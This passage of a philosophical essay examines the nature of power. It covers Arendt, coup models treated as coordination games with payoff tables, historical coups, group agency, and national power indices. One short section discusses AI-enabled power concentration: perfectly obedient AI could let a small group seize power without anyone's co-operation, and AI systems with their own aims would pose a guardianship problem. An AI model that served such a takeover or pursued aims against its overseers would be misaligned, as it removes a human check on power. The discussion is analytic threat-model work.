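*Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, a philosophical defence of Arendt, holds that violence and power are distinct and even antithetical. Part of this distinction is only a choice of words. Weber could say that a robber with a knife has power over his victim, whereas Arendt would say that the robber is using violence, but both would expect the victim to hand over the money. Arendt's claim that a gun cannot produce power also follows from her definition of power as acting together by agreement.

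But part of Arendt's argument does not depend on her vocabulary. In terms of armed force and command, she claims that force is useless to a ruler without command, and that command depends on co-operation, which weapons alone cannot secure. Suppose two governments with identical arsenals face identical revolts, but only one government's soldiers are willing to fire. Judging by weapons alone, we would expect the same result in both countries. Arendt would expect different results, and the case of Hungary suggests that she is right.

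Arendt's stronger claim, that power and violence are opposites and that where one rules absolutely the other is absent, is much less convincing. A disciplined army is a group of people acting in concert, and its discipline makes it better at violence. Arendt also held that violence can destroy power but never create it. She accepted that Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But violence may sometimes create power indirectly. If a faction wins a battle in the capital, more people may join it because they want to be on the winning side.

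### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. According to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler could avoid this danger by having no army, as Costa Rica has done, but most rulers have enemies to defend against.

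McMahon and Slantchev think a serious threat can make a coup less attractive, because a general who takes over the government also takes over its enemies. If those enemies are about to overrun the country, power may not be worth seizing. This is their objection to the usual inference that rulers are in most danger from their armies when a serious threat forces them to make the army stronger.

In their model, an army of size m defeats an opponent of size n with probability m/(m + n), if its general is of average competence. The ruler's own guard has size 1 and the outside threat has size T. A loyal general has to defeat only the threat, and if he does, he keeps the benefits of his position, b. A disloyal one has to defeat the guard and then the threat. If he manages both, he gets the full benefit of ruling, which is 1, but the attempt costs him c whatever happens. His expected payoffs are:

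Loyalty: b × m/(m + T)

Coup: m/(m + 1) × m/(m + T) − c

The table shows the results if b is 0.5 and c is 0.1.

| Army (m) | Threat (T) | Chance of defeating the threat | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

With an army of 4, the general rebels if the threat is small and stays loyal if it is large. The dilemma remains, however, because the general rebels again if the ruler matches the large threat with an equally large army (third row). The largest army that would stay loyal against a threat of 16 is about 6, which has just over a one in four chance of defeating it. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always keep the general loyal, but sometimes only by keeping the army too weak to have a good chance of defeating the threat.

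McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups happen because rulers are uncertain about the threat. Suppose the ruler believes the threat is 16 and provides an army of 6, but the general, who has better intelligence, knows the threat is only 1. The general's expected payoff is 0.43 if he stays loyal and 0.63 if he attempts a coup, so he rebels. In the model, a competent general with fewer troops can also be just as safe as an incompetent one, and he costs less, which casts doubt on the common idea that nervous rulers should appoint incompetent generals.

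An army can also bring down a ruler by standing aside during a popular uprising, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the old one.

### Coups as coordination games

This model treats the army as a single weapon that the general commands, but he has the same problem as the ruler, because his officers may not follow him. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied what officers do once a coup has begun, using 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the views that it is a battle, which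 the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

Suppose an officer has to decide whether to join a coup. He wants to be on the winning side, and the worst outcome for him is joining a coup that fails.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | +1 | −4 |
| He resists | −1 | +1 |

If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected payoff is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, from joining and −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, from resisting. Joining is better if 5p − 4 is greater than 1 − 2p, which is true when p is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

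Suppose that ten such officers command all the troops in the capital, and the coup will succeed if at least six of them join. If each is sure that the others will join, they all do, and the coup succeeds. If each is sure that the others will resist, nobody joins and it fails. The weapons and the officers' opinions of the government are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

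The officer's political views change the threshold only if he cares about taking part or if his own decision might determine the result. If he just hopes the coup will succeed, its success will please him whether or not he joins, so this adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and the threshold stays at 5/7. If he would also be proud to have joined, and this pride is worth 1 to him even if the coup fails, the threshold falls to 4/7.

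This explains why plotters try to capture the radio station. Suppose the officer first thinks success and failure are equally likely, then hears the plotters announce on national radio that the army is with them. If 90 per cent of successful coups and 30 per cent of failed ones include such a broadcast, he should raise his estimate of success to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent, which is just enough to make him join. He also knows that the other officers have heard the broadcast and may be making the same calculation. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, describes this tactic, which Singh calls "making a fact", as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides.

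Singh found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking officers, which in turn succeed more often than those led by junior officers. He thinks this is because generals have the connections and influence to control what other officers hear, and because people believe them when they say the matter is settled. Sutton objects that generals may simply have more troops and weapons. Generals may also be better at judging when to attempt a coup. The correlation with rank fits all three explanations, so the stronger evidence for Singh's comes from cases in which the side with more force lost.

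### August 1991

In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it formally controlled nearly all the armed force in the country. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, opposed it from the parliament building in Moscow. A comparison of the two sides' troops and tanks would have suggested that the building would fall within hours.

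Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarises Singh's account of why the 1991 Soviet coup failed. Yeltsin's side told the public, the army and the politicians that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but it made the plotters doubt their strength. They became almost certain that their troops would not obey an order to attack, and called off the assault at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

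Nobody knows whether the troops would have obeyed. If they would have, the plotters commanded the force and lost because they did not believe they did, which can happen under the coordination theory. If the troops would have refused, the plotters commanded those units only on paper. Either way, their advantage in weapons did not decide the outcome.

Political opinions may still have mattered in this episode. A rumour that soldiers were deserting may have been easy to believe because many people could imagine soldiers sympathising with Yeltsin. Singh's claim that ideology does not matter rests partly on interviews in Ghana, where most officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice and that they had acted out of self-interest and responsibility for their men. They may have been right, but an officer who backed a coup for political reasons might also prefer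 to say afterwards that he was protecting his soldiers.

Singh's data begin in 1950, but Orbach gives two earlier cases. In February 1936, junior officers in Tokyo led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt, murdered several leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Some generals sympathised, and undecided officers began to think the rebels might win. The emperor then ordered the army to put the revolt down. He had hardly any force of his own, but even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and support for them vanished. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. When Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert it.

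As a defender of Singh could argue, the emperor's order probably worked in part by changing what officers expected of one another, but they had those expectations because they knew that most of their colleagues revered him. What Hume called "opinion of right" therefore seems to matter even in a coordination game, because it helps people guess what others will do. Whose opinion matters is a separate question. The Good Authority reviewer once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely, based on surveys in which a large majority of citizens rejected military rule, and later accepted that this was a mistake.

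Civilians can still affect the result if soldiers can see what they are doing. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the rebels captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan appealed to the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. A broadcast is also weaker evidence that a coup will succeed when there are many channels. If the plotters in 60 per cent of failed coups could make a broadcast, the officer in the example should raise his estimate of success only to 60 per cent, and he would stay loyal.

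### Buying, dividing and enforcing obedience

A realist could reply that rulers know all this and take precautions. If the ruler promises loyal officers a reward that raises the value of standing by a ruler who survives from 1 to 3, an officer will join a coup only if he thinks its chance of success is above 7/9, or 78 per cent. If the ruler instead makes the punishment for a failed coup harsher, so that an officer who joins one loses 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 11/13, or 85 per cent.

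Rulers can also divide their forces. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell argue in *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias* (2016) that governments in countries such as Thailand, India and Libya have used armed groups outside the regular forces partly to offset the risk of a coup. Suppose plotters have a 90 per cent chance of winning over the army, enough for an officer to join them even under the harsher punishment. If they must also win over a militia, and have an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, their overall chance drops to 81 per cent and the officer stays loyal.

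But no reward or punishment of this kind can raise the threshold to 100 per cent, because the ruler has to survive to deliver it. An officer who is certain the coup will succeed has nothing to gain from the ruler's promises or fear from his threats. This is why Hume was right to treat hope and fear as secondary. They can keep a regime going for decades and then suddenly stop working when people no longer expect it to last.

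A more reliable method is to choose officers who would suffer under any successor. Suppose an officer would lose 1 from a successful coup even if he had joined it, because the new rulers would distrust him. He expects 3p − 4 from joining and 1 − 2p from resisting, so joining is never better, however likely the coup is to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev note that Saddam Hussein recruited heavily for the Iraqi security forces from his own Sunni Arab minority. La Boétie described the same mechanism when he said that the tyrant's six thousand agents could not escape the law without the protection of the men above them.

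Sharing power may work too. Meng and Paine observe in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels usually last a long time. Rebel leaders have to give their commanders real authority to win the war, and after years of fighting together, leaders and commanders have reason to believe each other's promises.

So a ruler may need only a small loyal core, if it can punish the first people who disobey and everyone else knows this. Arendt accepted that a tyrant's helpers may be few. This is a good reply to the claim that a government cannot survive without the people's consent. It does not support the claim that force is the ultimate power, because the core obeys for some reason other than the ruler's ability to overpower it. If a ruler has six indispensable lieutenants, he may control each one individually because he can dismiss or kill any one of them with the help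 of the other five. But he cannot act against all six at once, so as a group they control him.

### Force that needs few hands

These arguments assume that a ruler needs many people to operate the weapons. Arendt wrote in 1969 that robot soldiers could conceivably remove that need and allow one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased. She wrote that nothing else could end the ascendancy of power over violence.

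Some recent writers on artificial intelligence, including Tom Davidson, think this could happen. They argue that a leader who wanted to seize power has always needed soldiers, who might refuse orders, and officials, who might deliberately work slowly. If AI systems could do those jobs and reliably obeyed their operators, a small group could carry out a coup without winning anyone else over. In the officer example, a machine that always obeys has no threshold, so it would take part whether or not it expected the coup to succeed. Work on extreme power concentration makes the broader argument that people would also lose influence over their rulers if the economy no longer needed their labour. These claims are about what future systems might make possible, and they assume that the systems would do what their operators wanted. If the systems had aims of their own, a ruler who relied on them would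 face the same problem as the sultan did with his guards.

Even perfectly obedient machines must take orders from someone, and the ruler has to trust the people who keep the codes, write the software and install the updates. There may be far fewer of these people than there were soldiers, but each could do much more damage. The plotters in the earlier example needed six of the ten commanders, but if one technician can redirect every machine, a plot needs only that technician. Automation could therefore protect a ruler from mutiny while making the guardianship dilemma worse. Proposed safeguards, such as requiring several people to authorise any major action or building systems that refuse illegal orders, would restore some of the old need for co-operation.

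The chain of command could in principle shrink to one person if the force consisted of machines that could build, repair and guard themselves. Hume's argument would not apply to this ruler, who would have no soldiers to persuade. Command of the force would still be distinct from the force itself, because anyone who stole the codes would take over the army. But unless that happened, the ruler could use all of the force without anybody's consent, which no sultan or emperor has been able to do.

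## Whether a civilization counts as a single agent

A ruler whose machines always obey is one person making one set of decisions. States, armies and civilizations consist of many people who may want different things, so before ranking them we have to ask whether they are agents.

Whether a civilization counts as a single agent affects which agent ranks as the most powerful. Suppose that one state is much stronger than the others and that a cabinet of ten people runs it. If humanity counts as an agent, it seems to rank first easily on the capability view, because anything that a person or a state can do, some part of humanity can do. If humanity is only a large number of people, the strongest state has the best claim. If a state is also only a large number of people, the cabinet has the best claim, because it can get the state's officials and soldiers to do things. The control and armed-force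 views are awkward to apply to humanity, because it has nobody to control except its own members, and although they have all the weapons on Earth, they have no outsiders to fight.

The argument for humanity moves too quickly from what a part can do to what the whole can do. A crowd at a railway station may include a surgeon, but if a man collapses on the platform, the crowd can help him only if someone finds the surgeon in time.

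### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent must form judgements about how things are, have goals, and be able to act on its judgements to bring the world closer to its goals. One of their examples is a small robot that finds cylinders lying on a table and sets them upright. A bakery that notices a rising demand for rye bread, aims to make money and orders more rye also qualifies, even if no single employee made all the decisions. A crowd at a station does not qualify, because it has no way to form a judgement or adopt a goal as a group.

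An agent also has to be reasonably consistent, since nobody can act on contradictory judgements. A group can fail this requirement even if each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose the three members of a town council have agreed to build a sea wall if, and only if, the sea will otherwise flood the town and a wall would hold it back.

| | The sea will flood the town | A wall would hold | Both are true, so build |
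|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts. Most judges may think there was a valid contract, and most may think the defendant broke it, yet most may also think he is not liable.

If all 64 combinations of the three members' votes on the premises are equally likely, six of them produce the contradiction, or about 9 per cent. A council that settled ten unrelated questions this way would have a 63 per cent chance of contradicting itself at least once. In a very large electorate voting at random, the chance of a contradiction on a single question rises to about 25 per cent, because majorities accept both premises a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of individual voters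 accept both. Real votes are not random, and people who discuss a question first may come to agree, so these figures are only a rough guide.

List and Pettit proved that when questions are connected like those about the wall, no voting rule can meet all of a small set of conditions. The rule must work whatever consistent opinions the members have, always answer every question consistently, and count all members equally. It must also settle each question by the votes on that question alone, and in the same way for every question. A group that wants to be sure of consistency therefore has to give up at least one of the other conditions.

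The council could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, but it would then build a wall that two of its three members oppose. If the wall must also be affordable, and each member rejects a different one of the three premises, every premise would pass by two votes to one and the council would build a wall that all three members oppose.

If the council instead votes only on whether to build, the majority gets its way, but the council has no agreed reason for its decision. When it decides next month whether to move the hospital uphill, it will have to discuss the flood from the beginning.

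A third method is to accept a statement only if more than two-thirds of the members do. A consistent member can accept at most two of the three statements that make up the contradiction, so the three cannot all have more than two-thirds support. With three members, however, the rule requires unanimity, and this council would reach no judgement about the flood, the wall's strength or whether to build. Ben and Cora could also let Ada decide everything. Her judgements are consistent, but the council would then have no judgements other than hers.

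Many real bodies treat their earlier decisions as binding, which makes the result depend on the order of the votes.

| The council votes first on | Results | What it must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| the flood and the wall's strength | Yes, yes | It should build the wall |
| the flood and whether to build | Yes, no | The wall would not hold |
| the wall's strength and whether to build | Yes, no | The sea will not flood the town |

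Each of the three sets of judgements is consistent, and in each a majority disagrees with the last step. Whoever sets the council's agenda can choose among the three sets without changing anyone's mind.

List and Pettit conclude that some groups are agents in their own right. Two councils whose members have identical opinions may reach opposite decisions because they follow different procedures, so the members' opinions alone are not enough to predict what a council will do. Critics reply that the opinions and the procedure together determine the decision, and that the procedure is itself only something the members do, so a separate mind would explain nothing more. Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that the conditions in List and Pettit's proof are neither natural descriptions of how groups judge nor natural requirements on how they should.

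These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a council has a mind. But to compare its power with somebody else's, we only need to know whether it regularly reaches decisions and carries them out. A council with a settled procedure often does, even if the procedure is partly arbitrary.

### A group that goes round in circles

Groups can have a similar problem with their goals. Suppose a federation of three blocs can afford one large project.

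| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Dam | Railway | Hospitals |
| East | Railway | Hospitals | Dam |
| South | Hospitals | Dam | Railway |

A federation of three blocs, North, South and East, is choosing between a dam, a railway and hospitals. North and South prefer the dam to the railway, North and East prefer the railway to the hospitals, and East and South prefer the hospitals to the dam. Whichever project the federation picks, two of the three blocs would rather build something else, so it can vote to switch from the dam to the hospitals, then to the railway, then back to the dam.

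Suppose each change of plan wastes 1 per cent of the remaining budget, and the blocs care enough about the projects to accept this loss. After thirty votes, the federation is back with the dam and has lost about a quarter of its money. In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) lists four properties that scholars of international relations expect of a rational actor. One is transitive desires: an actor that prefers the dam to the railway and the railway to the hospitals also prefers the dam to the hospitals. The federation's preferences are not transitive, even though each bloc's are.

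The federation can stop the cycle by allowing only two votes, the first between two of the projects and the second between the winner and the third. If the blocs vote for what they prefer each time, the project left out of the first vote wins. A chair who wants the railway can therefore hold the vote between the hospitals and the dam first. If the blocs anticipate this and vote strategically, a different project wins, but the result still depends on the order.

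Cycles arise only from some combinations of preferences. If three blocs each rank three projects at random, the chance of a cycle is about 6 per cent (12 of the 216 possible combinations). If all three blocs judge projects by their position on a single scale, such as cost, and like a project less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. So a group may behave as a sensible agent for years while its members disagree along a single scale, then stop doing so when a new issue divides them differently.

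### The state as a person

Hobbes thought the greatest human power was that of most people united by consent in one person, who can use all their powers as he wills. This person may be natural, like a king, or civil, like an assembly that acts for everybody. He called the result a commonwealth and contrasted it with a faction, where the use of the combined power depends on each member's will. For example, a thousand villagers who have agreed to follow one engineer can promise to finish a dam by spring, while a thousand who each decide every morning whether to work on it can't, even though they have as many hands.

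A king avoids the voting problem because he decides alone, but Hobbes's assembly still faces it and may need a chair or a fixed procedure before it has anything like a single will.

Wendt argues that states really are agents. He says that most of his colleagues write about states as if they were people but call this a useful fiction when pressed. He thinks it would be a miracle if theories based on this fiction worked as well as they do and referred to nothing real. He also argues that we cannot reduce a state's intentions to those of its members. A state's policy can survive after everyone who adopted it has been replaced, and no individual can fight a war or impose sanctions alone. Members may also carry out a policy that none of them wants, as the council would if it built the wall that every member opposes.

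The argument from miracles is not very strong, because a fiction can work for an ordinary reason. Engineers can often predict how an object will move by treating its whole mass as if it were at a single point, and this works because the parts hold together. In the same way, treating a state as an agent may work because its members are well organised, whether or not the state is anything more than those members. When comparing power, we care about how well the members are organised.

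Wendt also says that two states whose members had identical intentions would themselves have identical intentions. The two councils are a counterexample if we count only what the members think about the wall. He could plausibly answer that the members also intend to follow a particular procedure, but then a group's intentions depend heavily on its procedure.

He defends only a thin kind of personhood. If everything is physical, as he assumes for most of the argument, he thinks a state cannot be conscious and is at most a superorganism, like a beehive. But a state can be powerful without being conscious. Gilabert defines an agent as having power if it can voluntarily determine what happens, and something like intention seems to be enough for that.

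Wendt distinguishes states from looser groups by their centralised authority, which can impose binding decisions on members. He puts the European Union and international organisations in between, because they have institutions but are decentralised, which makes them less able to act. Humanity has no such authority, so by his standard it is a much weaker candidate for being a single agent than a state is.

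*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt's *The state as person*, doubts that any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. That is probably true, but an agent need not be perfect. A man who resolves to save money and then spends it all is still an agent, though his power over his own finances is limited.

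### Governments as bargaining offices

A more serious objection is that governments may not make decisions the way they appear to. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares foreign policy to a chess game that we can only watch on a screen. At first we assume that one player is moving the pieces to win. After several games, we might suspect instead that a loose alliance of organisations is moving them, each by its own routine, or that several players with different aims are bargaining over every move. For example, the players may move the black rook somewhere that loses their side a knight, because the move leaves the rook as chief guardian of the palace.

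Allison accepts that treating a nation as a single rational actor is often useful, but he argues that doing so hides how governments work. He tests this on the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis should have suited the single-actor view, because a small group of men were deciding together under the threat of nuclear war.

On 4 October, before anyone was sure about the missiles, officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. The successful flight came ten days later. The State Department spent some of that time pushing for less risky alternatives, such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over which of them should fly the plane. The CIA's aircraft were better at avoiding Soviet missiles, but the Defense Department wanted a uniformed officer in the cockpit. Air Force pilots eventually had to learn to fly the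 CIA's planes.

After the flight found the missiles, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a limited air strike on them. The Air Force had classified the missiles as "mobile," so instead of studying this option carefully, it planned a much larger attack of up to five hundred sorties. In the second week, civilian experts worked out that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days, which made the limited strike a realistic option, but Kennedy had already chosen a blockade. He then ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to think. According to the published accounts, the Navy did so, but Allison suspects from the position of the first boarding that the line stayed where it was. He admits that this part of his account is somewhat speculative.

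Allison concludes that policy is sometimes a victory for one group of officials, but more often groups pull in different directions and the result is "distinct from what anyone intended". Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of his theories and found that they needed substantial reformulation. The theories may therefore be a poor guide to what a government will do next, but the delays and misunderstandings are still hard to reconcile with a state that knows what its parts know.

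The United States can still be counted as an agent in the 1962 missile crisis, since it found the missiles, chose between several responses and imposed a blockade. But flaws in how its government made decisions affected how much it could do. Its aircraft might have been able to carry out a limited strike in the first week, but the President could not confidently choose one because his advisers had ruled it out without a proper study. Counting the country's planes and pilots would not reveal this limit.

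### Looking for the people in charge

If large organisations are so divided, we could look for the smaller groups that direct them. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", the idea that a small group always ends up running any large organisation. This suggests that we can test whether an organisation can pursue a goal by looking for a small, close-knit group that directs the rest. If we can't find one, we conclude that the organisation has no goals of its own and look for agents among its parts.

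A typical company passes the test because its senior managers direct it. A large university may not, if its departments choose their own research and the central administration mostly maintains the buildings. A government may contain several ruling groups, which need not match the official hierarchy. We might expect a ruling group in an army whose generals outlast presidents and choose their own successors, but not in a public-health agency whose director changes often and whose experts could work elsewhere.

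The test is useful because it stops us from treating everything with a famous name as an agent. If a ruling group can get an organisation to do what it wants, much of the organisation's capability is also the group's, and we shouldn't count them as separate rivals. However, a small group can have the same trouble as a large one. A junta of three generals could contradict itself as the council did, or keep circling among the same options like the federation.

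The test also relies too heavily on Michels's law. Wendt describes Karin Knorr-Cetina's study of high-energy physics experiments, which involve hundreds of people. Nobody is in charge of the whole experiment or knows all its protocols, but the participants produce knowledge that none of them could produce alone. This works because they share a goal and have a reliable way to divide the work. An organisation without a ruling group needs some other way to settle disagreements, and we should look for one before deciding that the organisation has no goals.

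### What a civilization could do and what it can do

If everyone co-operated, humanity could probably dismantle every nuclear weapon within a few decades, and no law of nature prevents it. That isn't enough to make it one of humanity's abilities in Tarsney's terms, because an agent can attain a result only if some strategy open to the agent would produce it. A plan for humanity consists of about eight billion individual plans, and nobody is in a position to choose them all.

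Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness does not support the claim. Ability covers what an agent can do across a range of conditions, perhaps including universal co-operation, but getting people to co-operate is most of the task. A man cannot lift a grand piano just because he could with help from nine passers-by, though he does have a way to move pianos if he can reliably persuade passers-by to help.

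Hobbes seems to have noticed a version of this problem. According to Field's *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014), Hobbes's early works treat a sovereign's power as the sum of the powers of all the subjects, who have given up their right to resist. The sovereign has this power whether or not the subjects obey, though Hobbes expected that fear would make most of them do so. Field argues that in *Leviathan* Hobbes came to see power as depending on the help people actually give. A king may be entitled to the service of a million men but able to use only the hundred thousand who turn up.

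A civilization may be unlikely to act together even if its members are mostly willing. Suppose a plan for the whole world needs the assent of 20 blocs, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each bloc would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of agreeing.

The calculation depends on the blocs deciding independently. If they all follow the same evidence or the same leader, they may agree or refuse together, and the chance of joint action could be as high as 90 per cent. A plan that needs approval from only 15 of the 20 blocs also has a better chance, passing about 99 per cent of the time. But if the plan needs everyone's participation, as disarmament does, the 15 must be able to make the others comply. Majority rule then helps a civilization act only if it already has some of the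 control Wendt looks for in a state.

Humanity has sometimes acted somewhat like a single agent, as it did against smallpox. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, and in 1980 its member states declared that smallpox no longer existed outside laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign, even though they were building thousands of nuclear weapons to aim at each other during the same years. The campaign meets List and Pettit's conditions quite well, because it had a goal, a way to find outbreaks and people who could respond to them. But smallpox was an unusually easy case for co-operation, since no government wanted to keep the disease and stopping it abroad protected people at home.

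Humanity may act as an agent on one issue and not on another. We can credit it only with the power to do what it has some working way to decide on and carry out, which is much less than what its members could do together.

### Markets, science and fashion

Much of what a civilization does involves no collective decision. If frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and people around the world drink less of it. Each person responds only to the price, but together they share out the smaller harvest. Thousands of scientists can transform medicine over a century by choosing their own problems and building on one another's results. In the middle of the twentieth century, most European and American men stopped wearing hats, although nobody ordered them to and hatters could not stop the change.

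These processes have large effects but no aims. Buyers, scientists and hat-wearers have aims, and so do companies and laboratories, but none of them needs to aim at the overall result. People often miss this. When hundreds of strangers attack someone for an unfashionable opinion, the victim may suspect an organised campaign, although each attacker may just want to be seen on the respectable side.

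A market does not have aims just because traders talk about what it wants. Wendt quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system is intentional if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as having intentions. But we can predict that coffee will become more expensive from the frost and the number of coffee drinkers, and adding that the market wants people to drink less does not improve the prediction. An agent with a goal would also have some tendency to keep to it, whereas if people switch from coffee to tea, the market will supply tea just as readily.

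On the capability view, a market, science as a whole or a fashion should not count as a powerful agent, because none of them voluntarily determines anything. Spinoza's broader idea of power, which covers anything that exists and acts, would include them all, but it would also include the Sun, which makes far more difference to the Earth than any government does.

On the control view, the answer depends on whether only agents can have power, as Lukes holds and Hayward denies. If Lukes is right, the market has no power, although a rise in the price of bread can change what people do, even against their will. Hayward's wider view may still better explain why somebody cannot afford the bread.

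The answer is simplest for armed force, since none of these processes has troops. They can help decide a war by making one side richer or giving it better weapons, but the armed force belongs to the state that buys the weapons.

An agent that can steer an undirected process may become more powerful by doing so. A central bank can move prices by changing interest rates, a government can pay for more research into vaccines, and a film star can bring hats back into fashion. But these agents don't gain the power to do everything the process can do. A government that pays for research into one disease may get a cure for another, or nothing.

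### Whether a coherent humanity would be a singleton

A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single agency at the top. According to an entry that Pablo created for the Effective Altruism Forum, humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent to constitute one.

Humanity does not behave like this now, as the arms race shows, although it came close in the campaign against smallpox. "Roughly" is a sensible qualification, because a stricter standard would exclude many states and some individuals. But a record of coherent behaviour may not be enough. If the 20 blocs in the example agreed on everything for a century because their interests happened to coincide, their behaviour would look just like a single agent's, but Barry would call much of their success luck. To find out whether they were a single agent, we would have to see what happened when a bloc wanted to leave,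 and whether the others could bring it back or carry on without it.

A humanity that passed this test would still not be a singleton if it had a much stronger neighbouring civilization, because Bostrom's definition also requires supremacy. A singleton may also be incoherent. One of Bostrom's examples is a democratic world republic, which could contain the three blocs that wanted the dam, the railway and the hospitals. Its parliament could be the highest authority on Earth and able to defeat any rebellion, yet spend its budget switching between projects. If the parliament limited itself to two votes, and its chair could reliably get any of the projects by choosing the voting order, the chair would have a better claim on this question than the parliament to be the most powerful agent in the world.

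## Why rankings of power mislead

Even if we knew which groups were agents and had accurate figures for everything they owned, ranking them could still mislead us, because a ranking puts everyone in a single order, and the facts about who can do what do not always fit into one.

### Adding unlike things

Many rankings of national power combine a state's soldiers, ships, banks, scientists and diplomats into one score. Kitchen argues that there is no standard for measuring such different resources against one another. This matters because states can't easily convert one resource into another. Someone with dollars, euros and yen can add them up because a bank will exchange them, but a country can't turn its submarines into doctors when an epidemic starts. States also want power for different purposes, such as deterring invasions, lowering other countries' tariffs and winning votes at the United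 Nations. A resource that is decisive for one purpose may be useless for another, so how much weight it should get depends on the purpose.

Researchers therefore have to choose the weights themselves, and Kitchen considers their choices essentially arbitrary. He adds that they check the results with a "smell test". If a formula ranked Belgium above China, for example, they would probably change it. This removes the silliest results, but the index then partly reflects what they already believed. Carroll and Kenkel avoided an arbitrary formula by using the outcomes of past disputes to work out how capabilities combine. But those were military disputes, and we have no reason to expect the formula to work for trade talks.

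One of Kitchen's examples is Nigeria, where a routine revision of the country's statistics in 2014 raised its gross domestic product by 89 per cent. Anyone who measured power by GDP would have had to conclude that Nigeria was now almost twice as powerful. On Beckley's proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, its score would have risen to about 3.6 times its previous level. A defender of these measures could reply that Nigeria had been that powerful all along and the old figure was too low. This is partly right, since a better estimate of a country's wealth can be a reason to think it more powerful. But people who already knew how many troops Nigeria could send abroad, and which of its neighbours would give way to it, had no reason to change their minds about either.

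Figures for military spending can mislead even when they are exact, because they measure the money spent rather than the forces it buys. If a warship costs twice its budget, spending rises but the navy still gets one ship. Corruption and veterans' pensions also raise spending without adding to a country's forces. This year's budget also leaves out the weapons that earlier budgets bought.

Kitchen recommends assessing power by domain, by which he means the aspect of another state's behaviour that one wants to affect. For example, we might first ask whether a neighbour will let our ships through a strait, and then which resources could influence its decision. He thinks adding up the components of power works best in economic, financial and technological domains, where most of them have a price. Even in the military domain, it is not obvious how to add tanks to satellites without knowing what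 kind of war to expect.

Advantages also take different forms in different domains. Sometimes rank matters, and sometimes the size of the gap or the distance from the leader does. The United States has more military aircraft than the next five countries combined, which is an advantage in quantity. Its financial advantage comes from its position in a network, because many of the world's payments pass through dollars and banks it regulates. It can threaten to exclude a foreign bank from those payments, but that threat has little effect on a guerrilla without a bank account. Using the advantage may also reduce it. Kitchen notes that American sanctions have led to calls for other ways of making payments.

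He suggests testing what an advantage would achieve in practice through simulations such as war games, in which people play the different sides and respond to one another. Over several rounds, a strong but less committed side may win the first and then lose interest, while a weaker side keeps returning to the issue. This is much like what happened in Vietnam, but a table of resources would not show it.

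Kitchen still calls aggregate power "a useful baseline for theory building" in social science, where researchers want to explain broad patterns such as how states respond to a rising rival. Someone studying hundreds of disputes over two centuries needs a figure for every state in every year, and mistakes about particular countries may partly cancel out. Conversion is also less of a problem over long periods, since a rich country that can't build a navy in a week can build one in twenty years.

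These are good reasons to keep the indices for research, provided that researchers test them for each use, as the capability ratio's poor record with disputes shows they should. The indices are less useful to a minister who wants to know what the country can do this year. An index may rank one country sixth and another seventh even though neither can make the other do anything. The minister would learn more from a narrower claim, for example that one of them could cut the other's banks off from dollar payments and the other could not retaliate.

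### Armies that beat each other in a circle

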